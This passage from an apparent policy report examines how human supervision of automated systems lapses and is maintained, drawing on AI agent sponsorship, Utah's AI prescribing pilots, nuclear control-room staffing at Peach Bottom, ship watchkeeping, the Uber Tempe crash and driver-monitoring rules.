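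Even an automatic transfer can leave the agent unsupervised. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that, without the notification workflows, agents "silently transfer" to the manager. The agent keeps its permissions, but the manager is not told that they are now responsible for it. An auditor who checked the register would find a current employee listed as sponsor of every agent. This may be worse than a blank field, which would prompt the auditor to ask who is responsible.

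Expiry dates deal with this better than succession does. An agent can receive its permissions in packages that expire unless the sponsor requests an extension and it is approved. If a new sponsor doesn't know about the agent and does nothing, the agent eventually loses that access. Microsoft is also previewing policies that require people to reconfirm agents periodically, and one that disables an agent after 90 days of inactivity. The inactivity policy would not disable the invoice agent, which is active every day. As of May 2026, organisations carried out the periodic reviews by hand, according to a staff member at Microsoft (2026).

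### Human review that is meant to shrink

Some supervision requirements include a schedule for reducing them, as in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a system that assesses patients who want to renew an existing prescription for a chronic condition. The system may not start new prescriptions, change treatment or handle controlled drugs. The state has agreed to waive certain rules for the trial, subject to conditions.

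The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases in which the conditions loosen. In Phase One, a doctor reviews and approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In Phase Two, the system issues the renewal and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards. In Phase Three, doctors review a random sample. After Phase One, the reviewer can no longer stop a renewal but may still be able to reach the patient before any harm is done.

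Accounts of the thresholds conflict. In Healthesystems' summary of the contract, Phase One covers the first 250 patients and Phase Two the next 1,000, followed by monthly review of 5–10% of cases. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The second version is considerably stricter, because under the first, prior review could end for a thyroid drug the system had hardly handled after 250 patients on common blood-pressure pills.

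Whichever count applies, the state also requires the system to show "consistent safety" before moving on, although its letter gives no figure for that. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians.

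If doctors still wanted more information on 9% of recommended renewals in later phases, about 90 of every 1,000 would go to the pharmacy before a doctor could ask for it. Doctors would see all 90 afterwards in Phase Two, but only about five to nine of them in Phase Three, when they review a sample of 5–10%. Most of the 90 would probably be harmless. The state's regulators reported no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, and Doctronic rated none of the disagreements it reported above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But these results come from a phase in which doctors caught the doubtful cases before patients took the medication.

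In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the trial. The state refused, mainly because a doctor was reviewing every renewal and so, it said, the programme was already operating safely. This is a sensible defence of Phase One, but it doesn't cover the other two phases, because the trial is designed to remove the doctor's prior review.

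A gradual phase-out is still better than keeping every review forever or dropping them all at once, because it gives the state a chance to learn whether the reviews are worth a doctor's time. The hard part is making sure the evidence from one phase applies to the next. Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may significantly change an AI tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny. If Doctronic changed its model after 250 supervised patients, the reviews of those patients would be weak evidence about the new model.

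In the summer of 2026, the trial was still in its first phase, with doctors approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agreement lasts 12 months from its execution (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), but its starting date is unclear. The medical board dates it to 6 January 2026, whereas Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* reports that the state signed it in October 2025 and announced it in January. It therefore expires in either October 2026 or January 2027. Unless the state renews the agreement, the waiver should end with it and the ordinary prescribing rules would apply again, so the trial could end before its phase-out begins.

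Utah has approved three more trials in which human review decreases over time. One, from Nolla Health, lets an AI system prescribe acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, reviews those for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, and then spot-checks at least 10% a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Each prescription will carry a clinician's name, so a pharmacist could easily assume that a person wrote it.

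The newer trials improve on Doctronic's in some ways. The medical board chose a physician to oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. The other two companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, so somebody has to take responsibility for the reduction at the time.

### More systems for the same supervisor

Growth in the number of systems per supervisor is the least visible way for a requirement to lapse, because it happens gradually. A pilot who divides her attention equally among four drones can give each one 15 minutes an hour. With twelve drones, she can give each one only five. She is at her console the whole time in both cases, so she satisfies a rule that requires her presence. Unless the rule also caps the number of drones, as the invented railway clause did, the operator can keep adding them without breaching it.

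There is usually a good reason to give human reviewers more cases. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes the state's new trials as a test of whether technology can expand access to care without replacing human medical judgement. In one trial, an AI system drafts home exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and licensed physical therapists review the plans in the initial phase (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). The more patients the therapists can serve this way, the better the trial has worked, but each plan gets less of their time unless the number of therapists also grows.

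A rule that sets a percentage for review does not keep the reviews thorough as volume grows, because their quality still depends on how much reviewer time the company pays for. Suppose a company must check 5% of its renewals each month and each check takes five minutes. At 2,000 renewals a month, the checks take about eight hours. At 40,000, they take about 167 hours, roughly a full-time job. If the company still has one doctor doing the checks on Friday afternoons, it can comply only by making each check much shorter.

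Departures can also increase the number of agents one person supervises. Suppose three employees who each sponsor five software agents leave, and their manager inherits the agents. She is now responsible for 15 agents that she did not set up, on top of her own work. Every agent still has a sponsor, so a dashboard would show no gap.

### Changing the policy behind the requirement

Drafters often refer to another document rather than spell out the supervision they want. A contract might oblige a drone operator to supervise flights "in accordance with its safety manual, as amended". If the manual requires two pilots on every watch and the operator later changes it to one, the contract also requires only one. The other party loses the second pilot without signing anything, and may not find out. Similarly, if a contract refers to whichever version of Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy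 on autonomous weapons, is current, rewriting the directive would change what the contract requires.

Citing a dated version prevents this, but a contract that cites the 2026 manual keeps the manual's mistakes as well as its two pilots until the parties agree on a change. Revision can also make a requirement stricter. After the medical board's protest, Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, according to HealthDay. The state and the company also agreed to adjust the scope of Doctronic's data reporting, starting with safety measures and leaving economic and public health outcomes for later. The regulators considered this consistent with the original contract, and it probably was, but the patients whose prescriptions were at stake had no part in the agreement.

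A statute can limit how far a department revises its own policy. US law requires the military to have a civilian-casualty policy that includes, among other elements, ways to share lessons learned and a public means of reporting casualties. In February 2025 the Army proposed eliminating both the action plan and the instruction that serves as this policy. If the Defense Secretary had accepted the proposal, the department would still have needed a policy with the required elements, though it could have assigned fewer staff to it. A separate statute covers the centre, and the department asked Congress to repeal it in May 2025. Both statutes were still in force when the inspector general reported a year later.

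## How do ships, reactors, hospitals and trading firms keep someone on watch?

Some industries had to prevent lapses in supervision long before anyone deployed an AI agent. A reactor, a ship, a hospital ward and a trading algorithm can each do serious harm within an hour if nobody is paying attention, and the people watching them work in shifts. Nuclear power has particularly exact rules on who must be present, but operators at the Peach Bottom plant slept on duty for months, which suggests that such rules don't ensure the people present stay alert.

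### At the controls at all times

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* requires a licensed operator or senior operator to be "present at the controls at all times" while a US reactor plant operates, even if the plant's own licence doesn't mention this. With narrow exceptions, only licensed people may work the controls. Anyone who adjusts other equipment that could change the reactor's power needs the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls. That operator therefore supervises the plant as a whole (on the loop) and must approve those adjustments (in the loop).

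*Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1976, explains the phrase "at the controls". It pairs the rule that an operator be at the controls with a design standard that requires a control room from which people can run the plant safely. The operator must therefore be where they can act, which is more than most presence rules require.

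The wording also implicitly covers shift changes. If the night operator arrives twenty minutes after the day operator has left, the plant has broken its licence, and the regulator doesn't have to show that anything went wrong in that time.

What operators tell each other at a handover is less strictly regulated than their presence. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) lists practices that the regulator considers necessary, including that operators stay in their areas "until properly relieved" and pass on the state of the plant in a formal watch turnover. But the notice states that its suggestions are not requirements. An operator who says only "all fine" and leaves may well have broken the plant's procedures, but the licence condition on presence is met as soon as the next operator is in place.

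The conditions also set a minimum number of people per shift, which the AI Act does not. NRC staffing guidance traces this minimum to a rule of July 1983. Some of the combinations are:

| Reactors at the site | Reactors running | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
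| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

A second reactor adds one person to the minimum shift if it is run from the same room as the first, and three if it is run from its own room, presumably because one person can't staff both rooms at once.

The first row shows that a machine can need supervision long after it has stopped, because the duty ends only when the hazard has gone. A plant with its only reactor shut down still needs two licensed people on every shift, and somebody with a senior licence must be responsible for the whole plant for as long as any unit contains fuel.

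While workers alter the reactor core, for instance by loading fuel, one condition requires a senior operator to supervise them directly. It also protects that operator's attention by barring the plant from assigning them any other duties. The staffing conditions contain no such ban for the operator on an ordinary night.

A resignation causes less trouble at a reactor than it did for the PrecisionHawk drone waiver, which depended on one individual. An operator's licence is personal and covers a single facility, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires an operator who has been out of the role to requalify before resuming it. But the plant's duty is to have a licensed operator at the controls, whoever that is. When one resigns, the plant still has permission to run the reactor and a duty to watch it, so it must find another licensed person before the next shift.

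### Asleep at Peach Bottom

On 24 March 1987, the NRC's regional office learned that control room operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the information came from a worker's anonymous tip. The NRC then put its own inspectors on watch. *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List* (Cowgill, 1987) lists shifts around the clock from 27 March, generally with one inspector in the control room at all times. On 31 March the NRC ordered the plant to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already down for refuelling.

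The NRC found that for at least five months, one or more of the control room staff, including shift supervisors, had periodically slept or been otherwise inattentive, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, adds that operators had at times left the control room area unattended, played video games or read material unrelated to the job. On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

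An empty control room plainly breaches a presence rule, but a sleeping operator is a harder case because he is still at the controls. The NRC rejected that distinction, stating in its order that operators must give the plant their full attention at all times and be capable of taking timely action. In effect, it read a capability rule into a presence rule. This is easy to do when an operator is visibly asleep, but would be much harder with one who is awake and not paying attention.

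The staffing minimum did not help much either. Requiring four people instead of one protects the plant only if their failures are reasonably independent, and four people on the same night shift share their tiredness and habits. A larger minimum might therefore have made no difference. The supervisors, who should have woken the others, were also asleep. The NRC concluded that managers at shift level and above either knew and condoned what was happening or should have known.

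So the check that worked was a worker willing to tell an outsider, which is a fragile basis for enforcement because workers may keep quiet if they expect to lose their jobs for speaking up. In 1990 the NRC fined the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, $240,000 for retaliating against three employees who had raised safety concerns about another plant, the Los Angeles Times reported. In the same article, industry spokesmen said that most fines followed violations that utilities had reported themselves, while the NRC said that workers, anonymous tipsters and its own inspectors exposed many of the violations.

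The NRC had warned Peach Bottom before the five months of sleeping described in the shutdown order. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of errors by four licensed staff and criticised a "generally complacent attitude" among the operations staff. A senior official made the same point in a letter to the company's chairman.

In August 1988, the NRC proposed a second, larger round of penalties, with a $1.25 million fine for the company and fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 present or former operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The NRC had never before imposed civil penalties on individual operators. Philadelphia Electric decided not to contest its fine, company officials told the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), and three other utilities that co-owned the plant were liable for portions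 of it.

The shutdown cost far more than the fines. Philadelphia Electric spent about $250 million on modifications, replacement power and its share of the fine before the NRC voted in 1989 to allow a restart, according to the Los Angeles Times. That is about 200 times the fine. The NRC ordered the shutdown because it "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would operate the plant safely, according to the *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1988) it sent to one of the operators. It did not need an accident or a near miss to do so. The company then had to submit a plan for full compliance before it could ask to restart, which put the burden of proof on the company.

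This strictness may depend on who is in charge. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complains in its blog post *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* that the NRC was far more lenient about sleeping staff in 2007, and it sees no reason for the difference. A consequence deters less when the regulator can choose whether to impose it.

An NRC memo on a commissioner's visit in March 1989, filed with Stello's paper, describes the company's remedy. The company had changed personnel from the shift managers up to the chief executive, hiring about half of the new managers from outside, and now based promotion on performance instead of seniority. It had created the post of shift manager to put more management on each shift, including nights. But four of the six shift managers were due to transfer to other jobs within six to ten months, barely long enough to restart both reactors. The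 company replied that it was training replacements, some at least as good. The memo still suggests that moving the current managers at such a critical point "may be a mistake", because new ones would need time to get to know their crews.

### Reactors that need less watching

The rules above assume a large plant with many people in its control room. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) introduced an alternative set of rules, called Part 53, under which companies have been able to license new kinds of reactor since 29 April 2026. Part 53 distinguishes plants that rely on their operators to limit the effects of an accident from plants that can do so by themselves.

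Plants of the first kind have no fixed staffing table. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, the company proposes its own numbers and must support them with an analysis of what people can actually handle. The NRC then approves the plan as part of the licence. For plants of the second kind, the plan must provide enough operators to "continually monitor" the fuelled reactors and must ensure "a continuity of responsibility" at all times during operation. The second phrase is worth borrowing because it is general enough to cover both a botched handover and a post that stays empty for three weeks.

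Part 53 also changes what being on watch means. Operators at both kinds of plant must be able to start a shutdown immediately "from their location", and those at the self-reliant plants must also be able to receive live plant data and promptly send out maintenance staff. An inspector can test all of this by asking the operator to show the data and demonstrate the control. This capability rule is therefore about as easy to check as a presence rule, at least for the equipment, but the inspector can't tell from this test whether the operator would notice a problem.

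Under older conditions, workers needed the operator's knowledge and consent to use equipment that could alter a reactor's power. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* instead requires an operator to be monitoring plant conditions while workers use such equipment, so the operator no longer has to agree to each change. The monitoring condition does not apply while the reactor adjusts its output to demand for electricity, provided that a protection system, an automated control system or an operator can immediately refuse an unsafe demand. Software may therefore hold the veto during these adjustments.

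The new rules are stricter about staffing records. A company must keep to its approved staffing plan until it has permanently shut the reactor and removed the fuel. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it must also send the NRC a yearly list of the operators at self-reliant plants, with additions and deletions, and an operator who falls behind on the training, examination or proficiency programme no longer qualifies for the post. A list like that would have made the job of PrecisionHawk's regulator much easier, although a yearly list can still be many months out of date.

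The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* for microreactors would let applicants include remote or autonomous operation in their designs, and would adjust staffing to match the operators' smaller role. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. Applicants could write their own fitness-for-duty programmes where safety does not depend on the operator's actions. The NRC would rely on targeted inspections instead of full-time resident inspectors.

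The reasoning is sound but incomplete. The proposal is limited to reactors with low potential consequences, which don't need four people watching each one. However, it would reduce both supervision and the chance of noticing bad supervision. Somebody at Peach Bottom could see the operators sleeping, but an operator who watches twenty reactors alone from a distant office has no colleague to report him.

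### Ships, trading desks and wards

Shipping rules set out the handover in more detail than reactor rules do. The STCW Code, the international standard for seafarers' training and watchkeeping, forbids the officer on watch to leave before being properly relieved. It also forbids handing over to someone who is unfit, so the outgoing officer has to judge the incoming one. If the relief arrives drunk, the outgoing officer must stay, even if tired, and call the captain, so the ship still has a supervisor while the problem is resolved. Neither the AI Act nor a typical sponsorship scheme for software agents has comparable handover rules.

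For the hours between handovers, ships use a bridge alarm:

1. At set intervals, the alarm prompts the officer to respond, for instance by pressing a button.
2. If the officer does nothing, it sounds on the bridge.
3. If there is still no response, it sounds elsewhere on the ship to call for backup.

The last step matters most, because it does not depend on the person who has failed. A similar alarm at Peach Bottom would probably have exposed three sleeping operators on the first night. It would not have detected the video games, since a player can press a button every few minutes without looking at the reactor. A seeded test, which plants a known error in the supervisor's work, would show whether that person is paying attention and not merely awake.

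Trading algorithms can do damage before a backup person has time to arrive. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 therefore requires firms that trade by algorithm to monitor their orders in real time and to have systems that raise alerts quickly. UK regulators fined Citigroup in 2024 over a trading error of May 2022, and they criticised the firm's monitoring as well as the original mistake. The case is a useful precedent for AI supervision because it held the firm responsible for having people and controls that would catch a mistyped order. But alerts only help if someone responds to them, and a trader who sees hundreds a day learns to dismiss them.

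The best evidence that what people say at a handover matters comes from hospitals. I-PASS is a structured handover routine in which the outgoing doctor covers how ill each patient is, what remains to be done and what might go wrong, and the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. A study at several hospitals recorded fewer medical errors after the hospitals introduced it. Because the study compared the same hospitals before and after, other improvements may account for some of the difference. Even so, it is evidence about harm to patients, whereas Peach Bottom only shows what happens when people ignore the rules. Repeating the main points back is probably the easiest part to copy. The system could require a supervisor taking over a group of AI agents to state which tasks are open and which outputs looked wrong before it accepts the change of watch.

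### Where the comparison with AI fails

In all these regimes, an identifiable person is on watch at any given moment and cannot simply leave. An AI deployer could adopt this rule immediately, but other parts of the regimes depend on features of reactors and ships that software lacks.

The most obvious difference is speed. A watch officer usually sees the other ship before a collision, and backup can still arrive in time. An AI agent with access to a payment system could send a thousand invoices while its supervisor is reading the first alert. The useful way to stop such a system is to set a limit beforehand, such as a cap on payments per hour, and let the supervisor decide whether to lift it. Part 53 already allows something similar by letting an automated system refuse unsafe demands.

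The number of systems is a bigger obstacle to copying reactor staffing. Three reactors with separate control rooms need ten licensed people per shift. At that ratio, a company with 300 AI agents would need 1,000 supervisors per shift, and more whenever an employee started another copy. No company would do this, and for most agents it would be a waste of money. Part 53's approach seems more promising, since the company has to show in advance how many systems its people can handle, and the regulator can reject its assessment. For AI agents, it would also need a rule for increases in the number of systems, because companies can add agents much faster than reactors.

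A control room also makes supervision easier to check. It has a door, fixed controls and a chair that is either occupied or empty, and in 1987 the NRC could put an inspector beside that chair. The supervisor of an AI system may be at home, with the right window open behind four others. A login record shows that the session was active, which is weaker evidence than a person in a chair, and Peach Bottom showed that even a person in the chair may not be paying attention. Cameras that track the supervisor's eyes, like those some cars use to monitor drivers, could restore some of the lost evidence, but few office workers would welcome them.

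The last difference is legal, and it may matter more than the others. Nobody may run a reactor without a licence, so Philadelphia Electric could not restart Peach Bottom until it had satisfied the NRC. Most companies need no licence to run an AI agent. If such a company discovered that its agent had run unwatched for five months, it could usually correct the roster and keep running the agent, unless a law, permit or contract allowed the agent to run only while someone was watching it.

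## What happened when automated vehicles needed a human watcher?

In 2018, Arizona let Uber test self-driving cars without a permit as long as someone sat inside. On the evening of 18 March, one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but she was looking down.

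### The crash in Tempe

On paper, Uber had a good capability rule for its operators. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), they had to monitor the road and the software, keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, take control in an emergency and record unusual events. They also had to train for at least three weeks and pass a written test and a driving test.

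The car depended heavily on the operator. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, to reduce false alarms and let the operator take control. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually.

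Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. It was relying on a person to replace that safeguard. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

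Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had used two people, one behind the wheel watching the road and one in the passenger seat logging events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made logging simpler, gave both jobs to one operator and used the change to put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers. The NTSB found that Uber's change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her of her duties. A colleague in the next seat would probably have objected to a driver who kept looking at her phone, although extra people on the shift had been little help at Peach Bottom.

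A camera inside the car recorded the operator looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier lap along the stretch of road where the crash happened. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final look began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

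The NTSB concluded that the backup driver was looking at her personal phone, which streamed a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a staff messaging program on her work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If they were right, Uber's own messaging program distracted her from the road. Either way, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

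Uber could have caught this behaviour on its cabin videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed videos and found 18 operators breaking its phone ban. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. But it usually reviewed videos only after someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no evidence that anybody had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. If her other trips resembled the last one, a supervisor who watched ten minutes of video chosen at random would almost certainly have noticed.

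Arizona checked even less. A 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, direct its movement if necessary. A new order, dated 1 March 2018, required companies testing empty cars to send the state a written statement about safety and insurance. A car with a person inside had to meet only the ordinary traffic rules. Uber therefore didn't have to send a statement, because its car had an operator, although the state had no way of knowing whether she was paying attention. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

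### The nearest human takes the blame

The legal consequences fell mainly on the operator. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and did not explain why. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, a felony. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

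*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the crash as an example of a wider pattern, in which a human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. The operator is the person closest to the accident but may have had little control over the system. Within days of the Tempe crash, the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

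Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify automation. An aircraft autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot is considered to have failed. By the same reasoning, a self-driving system could be judged to have worked correctly even if it handed over control at the worst possible moment, as long as somebody was in the seat.

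Elish does not claim that this always happens. Software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in the 1980s, and people blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The public learned of those accidents only after months of inquiry, whereas the Tempe footage was on television within days. She writes about public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside. She accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

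At the sentencing, the prosecutor told the judge that the operator "had one job and one job only", NHPR reported. The NTSB's findings, published after Elish's article, support part of this argument. The operator knew about the phone ban, had trained for the task and would probably have had time to act. She had more control over the outcome than the pilots and reactor crews in Elish's other examples, who had to make sense of confusing instruments. If operators faced no personal consequences, some would have less reason to put their phones away.

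But it was Uber that chose to have the operator work alone, switch off Volvo's automatic braking and leave the videos unwatched. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was inevitable without a second employee in the car. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. This division of responsibility seems fair, but the criminal case dealt only with the operator's failure. After Peach Bottom, by contrast, the nuclear regulator penalised the company as well as its operators.

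### Making the car check the driver

Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with two operators per car and a new camera. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video. This is driver monitoring, which uses sensors to enforce attention while the car is moving. Ordinary cars with automated features use it too, generally without the supervisor. It has developed roughly in this order:

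1. A sensor in the steering column measures torque, the small turning force of a hand on the wheel. It is cheap, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, or hang a weight on it.
2. A camera tracks the driver's head and eyes. This is closer to measuring attention, but sunglasses or an obstructed lens can defeat it, and it cannot show whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it.
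3. If the driver does not respond, the warnings escalate, for instance from a message on the screen to a loud alarm.
4. If the warnings fail, the car locks the driver out of the feature or brings itself to a controlled stop.

A controlled stop, like the last stage of a ship's bridge alarm, works even if the person on watch is asleep. A lockout protects later trips but can be dangerous when it takes effect, because a car that turns off its steering assistance returns control to the person who wasn't watching.

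Tesla's Autopilot shows how hard it is to tell whether measures to keep drivers engaged work. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts its speed to traffic, but the driver must supervise it continuously. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, investigated the system's crashes and its technology for keeping drivers engaged. After discussions with the agency, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The recall covered about two million vehicles, and Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

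The remedy was a software update that included measures for when drivers use Autosteer, the steering component, away from controlled-access highways. It also added a lockout, which would eventually suspend drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility", as quoted by Teslarati.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's recall update to Autopilot was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated vehicles and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse it. When the agency tested cars with the cabin camera obscured, it could find no difference in when warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The 20 crashes do not prove that the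 update failed, because the count does not include miles driven or a comparison with cars that had not received it. The camera test is stronger evidence because it shows that a driver could avoid any change the update made to the timing of the first warning by covering the camera.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, or about 99%, as remedied. The recall was extremely successful by the usual measure, but this figure counts installed software and would be the same if every driver had learned to defeat the monitoring.

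The wider problem was unresolved in September 2026. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transport secretary about 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the safeguards with the camera obstructed. NHTSA had at least begun to do so in 2024. It also had two separate investigations into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, one into traffic violations and the other into poor visibility. Full Self-Driving is Tesla's more capable system, but it still requires an attentive driver.

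The recall's results were uncertain, but it made the manufacturer answerable for drivers' inattention, because the agency treated predictable misuse by drivers as a possible defect in the car. If Arizona had applied the same reasoning to Uber's test cars, it would have asked how the company kept its operators watching.

### The UN rules

The United Nations vehicle regulations, which the EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries apply, make the requirement a condition of vehicle approval. A manufacturer has to demonstrate compliance to an approval authority before selling the car. The United States does not apply these regulations and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

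Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance systems, with which the driver remains responsible and must stay engaged. The system must monitor that engagement, escalate its warnings and stop the car if the driver remains unresponsive. It must also disable itself for the rest of the trip after repeated or prolonged inattention. Amendments that took effect in 2025 let such systems start some motorway manoeuvres by themselves, but the driver must still watch as closely as before.

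Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping. The driver does not have to watch the road while the system is on, but has to be available to take over. The car checks that someone is in the seat with the belt fastened, and looks for signs of availability such as eye or head movements. When the driver has to take over, the car issues a request. If the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, the car slows down with its hazard lights on and stops. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

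Both regulations are in force in late 2026, but they demand different amounts from the driver. Regulation 171 requires the car to detect whether the driver is paying attention, which a camera can only estimate, while detecting whether the driver is awake and in the seat, as Regulation 157 requires, is much easier. Regulation 157 can be more exact because it doesn't require continuous supervision. The NTSB's review of the research found that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, which suggests that dropping this requirement may be reasonable when the car can operate without supervision for long enough.

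### When the supervisor leaves the car

A robotaxi has no driver, so any supervision has to come from someone else. Germany legislated for this in 2021. Its road traffic act requires driverless vehicles in approved areas to have a "technical supervision", meaning a person who must be able to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

If a lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle must put itself into a safe state, propose a way round and wait for the supervisor to approve it. The supervisor is in the loop for that decision, but during the rest of the journey only has to respond to the vehicle's signals, not watch continuously. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must also enter a safe state by itself. The vehicle's keeper must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks, and must store data, including the times of approved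 manoeuvres, and supply them to the federal authority on request.

The German arrangement depends on the vehicle detecting when it needs help. Uber's car would have been unsuitable because it did not recognise the emergency until just over a second before impact. The act also sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. If twenty vehicles stopped in a snowstorm, the supervisor might take a long time to get to the last one. Passengers would be safe waiting in most places, but the stopped vehicles could dangerously delay an ambulance behind them.

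The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the duty of supervision on a company, so, as with reactors, the duty continues when an individual supervisor resigns. When nobody in the car is responsible for driving, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The operator must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The regulator can issue compliance notices and fines, and can suspend or withdraw the licence. The act leaves most of the detail, including any staffing ratio, to regulations. The government says it intends to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027, so in late 2026 nobody can yet breach these licence terms.

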